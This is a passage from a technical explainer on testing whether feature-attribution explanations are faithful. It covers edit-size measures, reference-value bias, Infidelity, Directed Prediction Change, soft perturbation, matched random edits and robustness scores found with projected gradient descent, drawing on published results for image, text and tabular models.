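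MAD-weighted L1 = the sum over columns of |change| ÷ MAD

In their house table, the MAD is 2,500 for area and 1 for floors. For a two-floor house of 3,000 square feet, one edit doubles the area and another adds a floor.

| Measure | Area from 3,000 to 6,000 | Floors from 2 to 3 | Larger edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 without weights | 3,000 | 1 | Area |
| Gower's distance | 0.079 | 0.083 | Floors |
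| MAD-weighted L1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Area |

Gower's distance depends on each column's extreme values, so a single mansion of 100,000 square feet in the table would make every ordinary change in area look tiny. MAD is much less sensitive to outliers, but if more than half the rows in a column share a value, MAD is zero and the formula fails.

Gower's distance can also make changes of category look large. In Mayne and colleagues' table of patients, changing the patient's sex counts as much as changing their age from 30 to 80. They use ranks for ordered categories such as education, so the step from first to second grade counts as much as the step from a bachelor's to a master's degree.

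Mayne and colleagues also define a weighted L2 distance that divides each squared change by the column's standard deviation. The units don't cancel, so doubling the area counts as about 3,120 and adding a floor as 0.89. Dividing by the variance instead removes the units and gives 1.08 and 0.80.

### Naturalness is a separate measurement

An edit can be small and produce nonsense, or large and produce a perfectly ordinary text. Distance compares the edited input with the original, while naturalness compares it with inputs in general. For text, a common measure of naturalness is perplexity, which comes from the probability a language model gives to each token in its context:

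perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity means more natural text. If a language model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is 5.6. Replacing the last token alters 25% of the tokens, whatever the replacement. An equally likely token leaves the perplexity unchanged, while one with probability 0.00001 raises it to 56.

Chiang and colleagues' edits show why both measurements are useful. Replacing "illegal" with "illiegal" keeps the meaning but makes the text less natural. Another edit replaces it with "here", an ordinary word that changes the sentence's meaning. In tabular data, an edit can keep every value within its column's range and still produce an unusual input, such as a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms.

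A natural text can still be unfamiliar to the tested model. A fluent paragraph of contract law has low perplexity, but a classifier trained on film reviews may never have seen anything like it. For images, *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measures familiarity by how far the tested model's internal representation of the edited image is from its representation of the nearest training image. The paper also measures how much information an edit removes by how much the edit weakens the model's class scores.

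Picard and colleagues compared 11 ways of replacing pixels, including black, noise and blurring. The existing methods that removed more information also produced less familiar images. Filling the gap with a generative model can make the image look natural but leave the evidence in place. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues constructed a replacement image that produces almost no activity just before the classifier's final layer. This improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar, but the replacement has to be made separately for each classifier.

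### The bias from a fixed reference value

Many tests remove a feature by setting it to a fixed reference value, such as black for a pixel. This changes some features more than others. Suppose a model's output is 1 × (bright pixel) + 5 × (dark pixel), where the bright pixel is 0.9 and the dark one is 0.1, so the output is 1.4. The table shows the effect of replacing one pixel at a time.

| Reference value | Bright pixel moves by | Output changes by | Dark pixel moves by | Output changes by |
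|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (grey) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

With black as the reference, the bright pixel seems more important because its value changes nine times as much as the dark pixel's, but the dark pixel matters five times as much per unit of change.

Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The ranking with the bright pixel first orders pixels by how much of the output comes from their not being black. The ranking with the dark pixel first orders them by how much the output would change if each were moved by the same small amount. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, call the first kind of attribution baseline-oriented and the second local. A tester needs a baseline-oriented attribution to account for the current output and a local one to learn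 how the model reacts to small measurement errors.

In the extreme case, a feature already equals the reference value. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that several common attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, then give the feature a score of zero even if the prediction depends on it. The usual removal tests can also miss the feature's importance, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. Both the explanation and the test may therefore miss the importance of a black dog in a picture. Blurring has a similar weakness when the important part of the picture is already blurred.

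Picard and colleagues prove that the reference can determine which attribution method scores best, even when the model only computes a weighted sum. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives the best ranking when the test sets pixels to zero, but the gradient alone gives the best ranking when the test adds random noise, since noise moves every pixel by the same amount on average.

Hsieh and colleagues checked how much this matters for real networks by running insertion and deletion tests with reference values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Three of the attribution methods used zero as their own reference: Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out (which blanks one feature at a time) and SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others). The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) on MNIST, a set of handwritten white digits on black backgrounds.

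| Attribution method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66 | 116 | 271 | 482 | 648 |
| Leave-one-out | 120 | 205 | 425 | 712 | 957 |
| Integrated Gradients | 135 | 133 | 259 | 305 | 372 |
| Plain gradient | 215 | 162 | 210 | 305 | 364 |
| Random order | 453 | 426 | 393 | 451 | 496 |

When the test also used zero, these three methods ranked in the top three of nine on both deletion and insertion. When the test used white, SHAP and leave-one-out did worse than a random order on deletion. The attributions were the same in both cases, so a published result that used only one reference value could have shown SHAP as either the best method or one of the worst.

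The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, where Integrated Gradients also had the best insertion score at 0.25, but it was clear in text. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, SHAP had the best insertion score when the test replaced missing words with zero vectors. When the test used random word vectors instead, SHAP scored 0.07, below the 0.10 for a random ranking.

Value Zeroing is an attribution method for language models that directly measures the effect of zeroing. Huang and Chan therefore argue that, in theory, no method should beat it on insertion and deletion tests that measure the change in probability. They expect its advantage to be weaker when the test counts flips.

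Varying the reference value is an easy check. Hsieh and colleagues instead avoid reference values and look for the smallest change to the highlighted features that flips the prediction.

### Infidelity

Another solution is to let edits differ in size and ask the attribution to predict their effects. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define Infidelity as the average squared error of these predictions:

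Infidelity = average over edits of (predicted change − actual change)²

The predicted change is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the amount the edit subtracts from that feature. A perfect score is 0.

In the two-pixel model, the gradient gives attributions of 1 and 5. Multiplying these by the distance each pixel moves when blackened gives predictions of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the bright pixel and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the dark pixel. Both predictions are correct, so Infidelity is 0. The baseline-oriented attributions are 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying them by the same distances gives predictions of 0.81 and 0.05, and the average squared error is 0.105.

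Baseline-oriented attributions already include the distance between the input and the baseline, so multiplying them by that distance again unfairly counts it twice. If the tester instead takes each score as the full effect of blackening the pixel, these attributions have no error, while the gradient's error is large. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing local and baseline-oriented attributions separately.

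Infidelity still requires choosing the edits, and Yeh and colleagues prove that different choices make different attribution methods optimal. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, while occlusion, also called leave-one-out, is optimal for setting one feature at a time to zero. For images, they suggest removing whole squares, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel still reveal most of what it showed.

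Large edits also have more influence on the score. If an attribution is wrong by 1 for some feature, the squared error is 0.01 when the feature moves by 0.1 and 0.81 when it moves by 0.9. A method that ranks features perfectly but doubles every attribution gets a poor score. Some related tests in an online catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) use a correlation instead, which ignores the overall scale.

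### Directed Prediction Change

Iselborn and colleagues wanted a faster way to test local attributions. The usual removal test gives higher scores when the output falls early, so it can give a correct local attribution a low score. In the two-pixel model, the grey reference makes the dark pixel brighter, and the output rises by 2.0. The gradient predicts this rise, but the test would give a higher score if the output fell.

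Directed Prediction Change (DPC) corrects for the direction of the edit. When step t changes feature i:

DPC = sign of the attribution × sign of the edit × (output after step t − output before it)

If an edit that raises the feature counts as positive, DPC is positive whenever the attribution predicts the right direction. For the dark pixel, DPC is (+1) × (+1) × 2.0 = 2.0. The tester goes through the features twice, once from most to least important and once from least to most, then compares the two curves, giving more weight to early steps.

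Iselborn and colleagues tested 4,744 explanations, using photographs of skin lesions and records of loan applicants. For models that compute a weighted sum, the gradient is exactly the right local explanation, yet the usual test rated it about as low as random scores. DPC rated it well above the other methods. On the skin images, DPC needed 40 runs of the model per explanation, while Infidelity needed 640 random edits for a reliable result. DPC had a median speedup of almost tenfold and gives the same result every time.

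DPC and Infidelity agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.71 after adjusting for their opposite scoring directions, but they disagreed strongly across LIME settings on one of the loan models. Iselborn and colleagues blame Infidelity, partly because its scores were almost identical for many settings. They acknowledge that DPC is less accurate on images, where one step changes many pixels and some may move in opposite directions.

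DPC accounts for the direction of an edit but not its size. With a black reference, the bright pixel has a DPC of 0.9 and the dark one 0.5, so ranking the bright pixel first still gives a better score. A tester who wants the effect per unit of movement has to divide the DPC by the distance moved or move every feature the same distance.

### Choosing a measure

For images, the share of pixels altered is a reasonable measure of edit size when the test replaces whole regions, but the tester should also report L2 distance, because edits that alter the same share of pixels can change their values by very different amounts. For noise or other faint changes, the share is usually 100%, so L2 or L-infinity is more useful. If the test uses a reference value, at least one more run with a different value will show whether the ranking depends on it.

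For text, normalised edit distance in tokens is the best default because it is easy to reproduce, counts insertions, and doesn't depend on a sentence encoder. Embedding distance can supplement it if the tester first checks that the encoder puts a negated sentence further away than a paraphrase. Perplexity belongs in a separate column, since a score that combined it with distance wouldn't show whether an edit was large or just unusual.

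For tabular data, Gower's distance suits a mix of numerical and categorical columns, and L1 distance weighted by median absolute deviation (MAD) is safer for numerical columns with outliers. The tester should also report how many columns changed, because one large change and several small ones can have the same total distance.

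## Comparing explanations at equal edit size and against random edits

A tester who can measure edit size can also hold it equal across explanations, so that none gains an advantage by altering more of the input. But holding size equal doesn't show how far other edits of that size would move the prediction. The tester needs random edits to measure that, and these are harder to match than they seem.

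### Altering the same number of words

The simplest approach is to alter the same number of top-ranked words for every method. Huang and Chan do this in one of their tests on the open language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They remove 5% of the tokens at a time, in order of importance, and record how often the prediction has flipped after each of 20 steps.

This kind of test uses only the order of the scores. Suppose one method scores "amazingly" at 0.9 and "well" at 0.1, while another scores them at 0.5 and 0.4. With k = 2, the tester deletes the same two words for both methods and gets the same result, although the first method gives "amazingly" nearly all the credit. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed a test that uses the scores themselves.

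### Soft perturbation

Their test randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. The expected share kept equals the word's attribution score, so a word scored at 0.9 stays mostly intact. This gives a soft version of sufficiency. The soft version of comprehensiveness reverses the rule, so high-scoring words lose the most. *ReAGent* (2024) extended the test to language models that generate text.

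Huang and Chan's version makes one draw per word. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps its whole embedding with probability 0.8 and otherwise becomes a zero vector. They then compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the edit, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap. Call this distance D(keep) when the edit keeps the high-scoring words, D(remove) when it removes them and D(blank) when it blanks every word. Then:

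soft sufficiency = (D(blank) − D(keep)) ÷ D(blank), or 0 if that is negative

soft comprehensiveness = D(remove) ÷ D(blank)

Higher is better for both.

The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. If a method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the test keeps 1.6 words on average. A second method that gives them 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 assigns every word the same relative importance, but the test keeps only 0.8 words on average. The first method will usually get the better sufficiency score because the model receives twice as much text.

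Huang and Chan measured the problem using Llama on IMDb film reviews. The table gives the uncorrected results. Grad-ELLM is an attribution method they propose in the same paper.

| Attribution method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
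| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores beat every established method on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, the best of those methods. Random scores contain no information about the model, so their advantage must come from keeping more than four times as many words. The bias is much harder to see on comprehensiveness, where random scores removed 80 words on average and still did no better than Integrated Gradients, which removed 18.

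Zhao and Aletras checked how often each test rated a real attribution above random scores for the same input. Switching from whole-word removal to soft perturbation raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. This is an improvement, as they say, but even the higher shares are close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Random scores that keep more words could explain part of the poor result for soft sufficiency. They can't explain the even lower shares for whole-word removal, which removes the same number of words for real and random scores. Those shares may be partly due to ties, since the formulas treat every edit that raises the model's confidence as having no effect.

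### Raising the scores to a power

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their mean equals a target:

(1/m) × the sum over words of (score)^α = π

Here m is the number of words, π is the target share of words to keep, and α is the power, which a computer finds by trial and error. Scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.40. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.22, so a method with these scores needs α = 2 to reach a target of 0.22. A power below 1 raises the mean. Each method gets its own α, so they all keep the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

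Raising the scores to a power keeps the words in the same order but changes the ratios between their scores. In the example, the first word starts with twice the score of the second and ends with four times as much. If another method had originally produced 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, the corrected test would give both methods the same result at every target. The test therefore evaluates the order of the scores and part of their pattern, but it can't show which method's original scores were right.

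Scores of zero are a practical problem because zero to any positive power is still zero. If a method gives three quarters of the words a score of zero, no power can bring its mean above 0.25. The tester could add a tiny amount to every score, but the result at high targets would then depend mostly on how the method orders words it scores as irrelevant.

### What changed after the correction

Huang and Chan ran the corrected test on five datasets, three for classification and two for text generation. On average, random scores now came last on sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. This is strong evidence that random scores had done well earlier because of the extra words.

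The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring. On one of the two smaller models, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods, and on the other they beat two and tied with a third. On the 70B model, they beat three of the seven methods.

Some of this comes from averaging across datasets. Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1, because a partly blanked text sometimes disturbs the model more than a completely blank one. On one of the smaller models, the values for BoolQ run from 1.56 to 2.40, while none on the other four datasets is above 0.82. Without BoolQ, random scores on that model beat only ReAGent, the attribution method the 2024 paper is named after, and Grad-ELLM falls from first place to fourth.

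Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, though by only 0.520 to 0.517 on one of them. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines by looking at scores on the same corrected tests, while most of the rival methods ran with default settings. Its lead is therefore weaker evidence than the change in the position of random scores, because nobody had tuned the random scores. When the tests changed 5% of the tokens at a time for every method, Grad-ELLM did well on deletion. On insertion, which restores the top-ranked words first, only random scores and ReAGent did worse.

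The area under the curve also doesn't show at which targets the methods succeed. Huang and Chan report that attribution methods beat random scores only when the target is above roughly half of the words. They don't know whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. A tester who used only a 20% target could have concluded that none of the methods works.

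Another experiment suggests why random scores do well on comprehensiveness. When words are removed, a language model redistributes its attention over the remaining words, which can change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing words' meaning. Huang and Chan repeated the test with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text. Random scores then beat only one method on each of the smaller models, so some of their earlier success may have come from disrupting the model's attention.

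### Matched random edits

A matched random edit is the same size and kind as the edit being tested but alters parts chosen at random. It shows how much the prediction changes when the explanation isn't used to choose which parts to alter.

Some testers use only a few random edits. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares an attribution's order of words with five random orders, altering 12 positions. The attribution did better on 91% of the tested outputs under deletion and 78% under insertion. These percentages don't measure how much better it did.

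Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE) is a testing framework that uses 50 random sets of tokens for each input. In an invented example, a model gives a 20-word review a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and an explanation ranks the words.

1. The tester keeps the four top-ranked words, 20% of the review, and deletes the rest. The probability falls to 0.76. Score retention, the share of the original score that survives, is 0.76 ÷ 0.95 = 0.80.
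2. The tester draws 50 random sets of four words and measures score retention for each. The average is 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.18.
3. The explanation retains more than 46 of the 50 random sets, so its win rate is 46/50, or 92%.
4. The effect size is the gap between the explanation and the random average, in standard deviations: (0.80 − 0.55) ÷ 0.18 = 1.4.
5. The p-value is the chance of doing this well if the explanation were just another random set. Four random sets did better, so counting the explanation among the 51 sets gives 5/51, or about 0.10.

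The tester then averages the win rates over several hundred inputs. An uninformative explanation should average about 50%, or somewhat less if ties count as losses. This is a concern in short texts, where a random set may contain exactly the same words as the explanation.

The three numbers measure different things. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, attention weights for Llama-3.2-3B had a win rate of 86.4% and an effect size of 3.77. Gradients for Llama-3.1-8B had a higher win rate, 97.2%, but a smaller effect size, 2.50. The win rate doesn't depend on the size of each win, while the effect size increases when the random sets all give similar results.

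The p-value for a single input is coarse. With 50 random sets, it can't go below 1/51, about 0.02, even if the explanation beats them all. Correcting for tests on hundreds of inputs can then make real effects non-significant. That may be one reason why, when ICE was used to test four attribution methods for the older BERT model on five datasets, 17 of the 20 method-dataset combinations produced no significant result on any input. More random sets would make the p-values finer, but each one requires another run of the model.

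### Explanations that lose to random edits

The main ICE experiments covered seven small open language models, four English datasets and two attribution methods, attention and gradients. With deletion as the replacement operator, 18 of the 56 settings had a win rate below 50%. A test without random edits would have scored these explanations without showing that random words did better.

In some cases the explanation was plainly at fault. In a review containing the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient for Llama-3.1-8B ranked the word "a" highly but not the adjectives. This ranking lost to all 50 random sets. Other inputs with a win rate of zero showed the same pattern.

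But a win rate slightly below 50% is not evidence that an explanation is worse than random. Only 4 of the 18 settings used attention, and their win rates were 44.0, 45.4, 47.5 and 49.4%. The published 95% confidence interval for another setting, with a win rate of 34.2%, is 11 points wide. An interval that wide around each of the four win rates would include 50% for all but the lowest, so the other three are more accurately described as "no better than random" than as "worse than random".

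### Rankings that change with the edit budget

The choice of k can change which of two methods looks better. The table shows win rates for GPT-2 on German text as the share of selected tokens rises.

| Share of tokens selected | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| 30% | 57.0% | 49.7% |
| 40% | 61.7% | 47.1% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 42.0% |

The gradient is ahead at 10% and attention is ahead from 20% onwards, so the gradient would look like the better method if only the first row were reported. The gradient's 7.3-point lead at 10% could be due to chance, but attention's 24.6-point lead at 50% is too large for that. Attention may select many moderately useful words without ranking the most useful ones first, which would lower its score at a small budget.

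The French figures for GPT-2 need more caution because the published results contradict each other. In the main comparison of languages, the win rate is 15.8% for attention and 14.8% for the gradient, among the worst results in the study. In the sweep over k, the win rates for the same model and language are 47.6 to 49.0% for attention and 48.7 to 50.2% for the gradient across all budgets. The confidence interval for the 15.8% is 11.2 to 20.4%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The two runs may have used different texts or prompts. Without an explanation, neither set of French figures is good evidence that GPT-2's explanations are worse than random. The gradient's German win rate also differs, at 34.2% in the main comparison and 46.2% in the sweep at 20%.

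Changing the prompt can also reverse a ranking. With GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention beat the gradient by 10.7 points under a standard prompt and lost by 11.8 points under a shorter one. GPT-2 was right only 52% of the time with the standard prompt, barely better than guessing between two answers, so there was little good reasoning for either method to explain.

### Rankings that change with the replacement operator

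ICE repeats the comparison with a second operator, which fills the gaps with tokens sampled from the dataset, excluding a list of words that would give away the answer. ICE always applies the same operator to the explanation and the random sets, but the results for attention can differ widely between the two operators.

| Model and dataset | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with sampled text |
|---|---|---|
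| Llama-3.2-3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

With sampled text, the explanation for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI goes from far better than random words to somewhat worse, and its win rate falls from the highest of the seven models to the lowest. But on IMDb, sampled text raises both Llama models' win rates by more than 20 points. In five of the 28 settings with attention, changing the operator moves the win rate across 55%, the level that counts as weak evidence of faithfulness in ICE.

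The sampled words could themselves add evidence. In an audit of 490 edited texts, 3.7% contained forbidden words or fragments. The win rate in those texts differed by 3 points, which is not statistically significant and is too small to account for a 44-point gap. However, the audit didn't cover every way random words might suggest an answer, and the forbidden list for news articles contained no topic words.

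The choice of operator can also reverse rankings in images. When Rong and colleagues filled the removed pixels with a single colour, one of four versions of Integrated Gradients ranked last in one removal order and first in the other. It ranked first in both orders when they used their blended filling instead.

When two operators agree, as they do for Qwen on e-SNLI, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either one. If they disagree, the tester should report both win rates, since an average would hide the disagreement, and say which operator produces inputs closer to those the model will receive in use.

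### Random dominance

In some tests, random edits beat nearly every explanation, which *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls random dominance. One example is a model that looks for security flaws in computer code. Deleting the 20% of words that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72.33%, and deleting the top 20% from Integrated Gradients lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%.

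The study tested ten attribution methods on images by removing the top 10% of features. On MNIST's handwritten digits, three methods stood out clearly. On two collections of colour images, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, random removal did better than most of the ten. Random removal's advantage was weaker outside images. It was absent on IMDb reviews, where several methods beat the others, but present to some degree in the code data and in a set of Android programs.

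He and colleagues argue that random selection can never be a good explanation, so a test that ranks it first must be flawed. They suspect that out-of-distribution inputs cause the problem. An automatic detector flagged 10.15% of the original CIFAR-10 test images as out of distribution. It flagged 64.24% of the images with their top-ranked features removed, and 99.99% of the images showing only those features on a black background.

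These figures show that the edits produce strange images, but that alone can't explain random dominance. Random and guided edits removed the same number of features. If the resulting images were equally strange, the strangeness would affect both scores equally, and the better explanation would still get the better score. Random removal must therefore do some additional damage.

### What a matched random edit leaves unmatched

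*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) identifies the shape of the edit as a likely source of this damage. Its experiments masked pixels in ImageNet photographs in the order given by six attribution methods and in random order. When few pixels were masked, random masking lowered the model's score faster than masking guided by the explanations. This difference gradually disappeared as the masked share grew.

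Random masking scatters pixels over the whole picture, while a method like Grad-CAM marks a connected region. The three attribution methods whose masks were also scattered always beat the three with connected masks. To separate shape from content, the researchers selected a region with Grad-CAM and masked random pixels inside it. At the same pixel count, this lowered the score faster than masking in Grad-CAM's order or masking random pixels across the whole image.

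Both the marked region and the scattering of masked pixels matter, because Grad-CAM's order should have done best if only the region mattered, and random masking of the whole picture should have done best if only scattering did. The comparison doesn't separate the two perfectly because, as the study acknowledges, changing the location, scatter or number of masked pixels also affects the other two.

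This weakens the common argument that any artefact cancels out because matched random edits are just as unnatural as the tested edit. An edit may lower the model's confidence partly by removing evidence and partly by making the input strange.

| Edit of the same size | Drop from lost evidence | Drop from strangeness | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by the explanation | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
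| Random | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The edit based on the explanation altered three times as much evidence as the random edit, but the explanation still scores worse in the comparison. Subtracting the random edit's result removes the artefact only if both edits make the input equally unusual, and altering the same number of parts doesn't ensure that.

The same thing happens in text. Deleting "amazingly well" from the cop-story review leaves "A cop story that understands the medium", which still reads correctly. Deleting "story" and "medium" instead leaves "A cop that understands the amazingly well", which is ungrammatical and has a different subject. Both edits remove two of the nine words. The bias can also favour an explanation. If a method gives a high rank to a token that the prompt's format depends on, deleting that token may disrupt the model's output far more than deleting a typical word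 would, and the method will beat random edits without having found any evidence.

In one of the smaller ICE experiments, comparison with random edits failed badly to cancel the artefact. On 100 short film reviews, attention weights for GPT-2 had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion, but only 12.9% and 13.4% with two kinds of placeholder token. The random sets contained just as many placeholders, so if the artefact had cancelled, the win rate should not have fallen so far below 50%. GPT-2 produces degenerate output when given such placeholders. Either the damage depended on which positions they filled, or the model gave nearly the same output every time and the test counted ties as losses. In both cases, the win rate no longer measured faithfulness.

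Matched random edits are still worth running because they account for the average effect of removing a given number of words, including the loss of evidence that makes any six deletions flip a ten-word review. But they can't fix a poor replacement operator. A model trained on inputs with random gaps would better handle both the random edits and those chosen by the explanation, though the results would then apply to that model, not the original one.

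### Trend tests

He and colleagues avoid removing the evidence. In two of their three tests, they plant a backdoor by training the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. They then know one feature that the model relies on.

The first test saves copies of the model while it is learning the backdoor. As the model's confidence in the chosen answer grows, a faithful explanation should mark more of the trigger. He and colleagues measure the correlation between these two trends. In one example, it was 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. The second test uses the finished model and gradually reveals the trigger, from 10% to 100% of its pixels. In one example, the correlation was −0.880 for the plain gradient and 0.948 for Integrated Gradients, so a method can pass one test and fail the other.

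The third test needs no backdoor. It compares how much the model's training error changes between checkpoints with how much the explanation changes. The explanation should change less as the training error levels off.

On CIFAR-10, where random selection had done better in removal tests, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.62 over the three tests and occlusion averaged 0.71. He and colleagues conclude that these methods had been faithful all along. The backdoor tests support this for the trigger, but the trigger is a white square in a fixed position, which is easier to find than the mixture of features a network uses to recognise a horse. The third test is weaker evidence still, because an explanation that marks the wrong pixels could also stabilise as training ends. Trend tests are a good check on whether a removal test gave a misleading result for a method, but they don't show what the model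 relied on in an unaltered input.

### Building a closer match

A tester can match random edits to the tested edit on more than the number of altered parts. For an image, moving the explanation's mask to a random position preserves its size and shape. For text, the tester can delete random phrases when the explanation marks phrases, and choose random words of the same grammatical type when it marks single words. The tester can also generate many random edits and keep only those whose perplexity is close to that of the tested edit.

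Soft perturbation allows an especially close match because the tester can shuffle a method's own scores among the words. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 might become 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Shuffling leaves the average number of words kept exactly the same, with no need for a power correction, so any difference in the results must come from which words received the high scores. This gives each method its own baseline, but comparing two methods at the same edit size still requires Huang and Chan's correction.

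Random words can also be matched too closely. If they must have the same grammatical type, position and sentiment as the words they stand in for, they will often be equally important to the model, and a good explanation will then do no better than random choice. The tester should match features that affect how natural the edited input looks, and let chance determine how much evidence the random words carry for the prediction.

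## Finding the smallest perturbation of the highlighted features

The removal tests fix the edit and measure how much the prediction changes. Hsieh and colleagues instead look for the smallest edit to the highlighted features that changes the predicted class, and use the size of that edit as the score. They need no reference value, because the search can move each feature in whichever direction works best.

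### Two scores for each explanation

For a set of features S, they define Robustness-S as:

Robustness-S = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ = 0 outside S

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for the input x, δ lists the change to each feature, and ‖δ‖ is the total size of the change. The experiments measure this size with the L2 distance.

An explanation splits the features into a highlighted set and the rest, and each set gets its own score. If the explanation is faithful, a small change to the highlighted features should flip the prediction, so their score should be low. It should take a large change to flip the prediction using only the other features, so their score should be high. The two scores correspond roughly to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

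A targeted version looks for the smallest change that produces one particular class. Hsieh and colleagues used it to explain why a model classified a handwritten digit as a 7 rather than a 9 or a 2. With 9 as the target, the explanation highlighted the upper left of the image, where extra white pixels would make the 7 look like a 9. With 2 as the target, it highlighted the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would turn the 7 into a 2. A test that blackens pixels would miss these areas because they are already black.

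### A linear example

Suppose a model multiplies three features by the weights 3, 4 and 1, adds up the results, and predicts "positive" if the total is above a threshold. The current total is 5 above it, so the margin is 5. For a change of a given L2 size, the total falls fastest when each feature moves in proportion to its weight. This gives:

Robustness-S = margin ÷ √(sum of the squared weights in S)

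For the first two features, the square root is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. The best change lowers the first feature by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, which lowers the total by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For the third feature alone, the score is 5 ÷ 1 = 5.

| Highlighted features | Smallest change to these (lower is better) | Smallest change to the rest (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 5.00 | 1.00 |
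| First | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Second | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| First and second | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| All three | 0.98 | No flip possible |

The formula uses the weights, and it depends on the features' current values only through the margin. If the second feature were zero, it would add nothing to the total but would still have the best score of any single feature. The score therefore measures local importance, and for a linear model, ranking features by gradient size gives the best possible result.

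The score also depends on the choice of distance. With L1, the smallest perturbation changes only the highlighted feature with the largest weight, so highlighting the first two features gives a score of 1.25, no better than highlighting the second alone. With L-infinity, every highlighted feature can change by the full amount, so the first two give 5/7, or about 0.71.

### Why the sets must be the same size

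Adding features to the highlighted set can never raise its Robustness-S, because any change allowed within the smaller set is also allowed within the larger one. It also shrinks the set of remaining features, whose score can only stay the same or rise. Highlighting more features therefore never worsens either score, and highlighting all of them gives the best possible result on both, so a tester still has to compare sets of equal size.

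Hsieh and colleagues do this for images by scoring the top 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 45% of the features, then taking the area under the curve. The small sets are the most informative. In a linear model with many features and no dominant ones, perturbing a random share q of the features takes a change about 1/√q times as large as perturbing all of them to get the same effect. That is 4.5 times as large at 5% but only 1.5 times at 45%. No subset can require a smaller change than the full set, so at 45% even a perfect ranking could reduce the required change by only about a third compared with a random one.

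### Attacks find upper bounds

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model:

1. Choose a radius, the largest change the attack may make.
2. Move the features in S a short step in the direction that most weakens the predicted class, and leave all other features at their original values.
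3. If the total change now exceeds the radius, shrink it to fit.
4. Repeat for up to 100 steps. If the prediction flips, try a smaller radius, and if not, a larger one.

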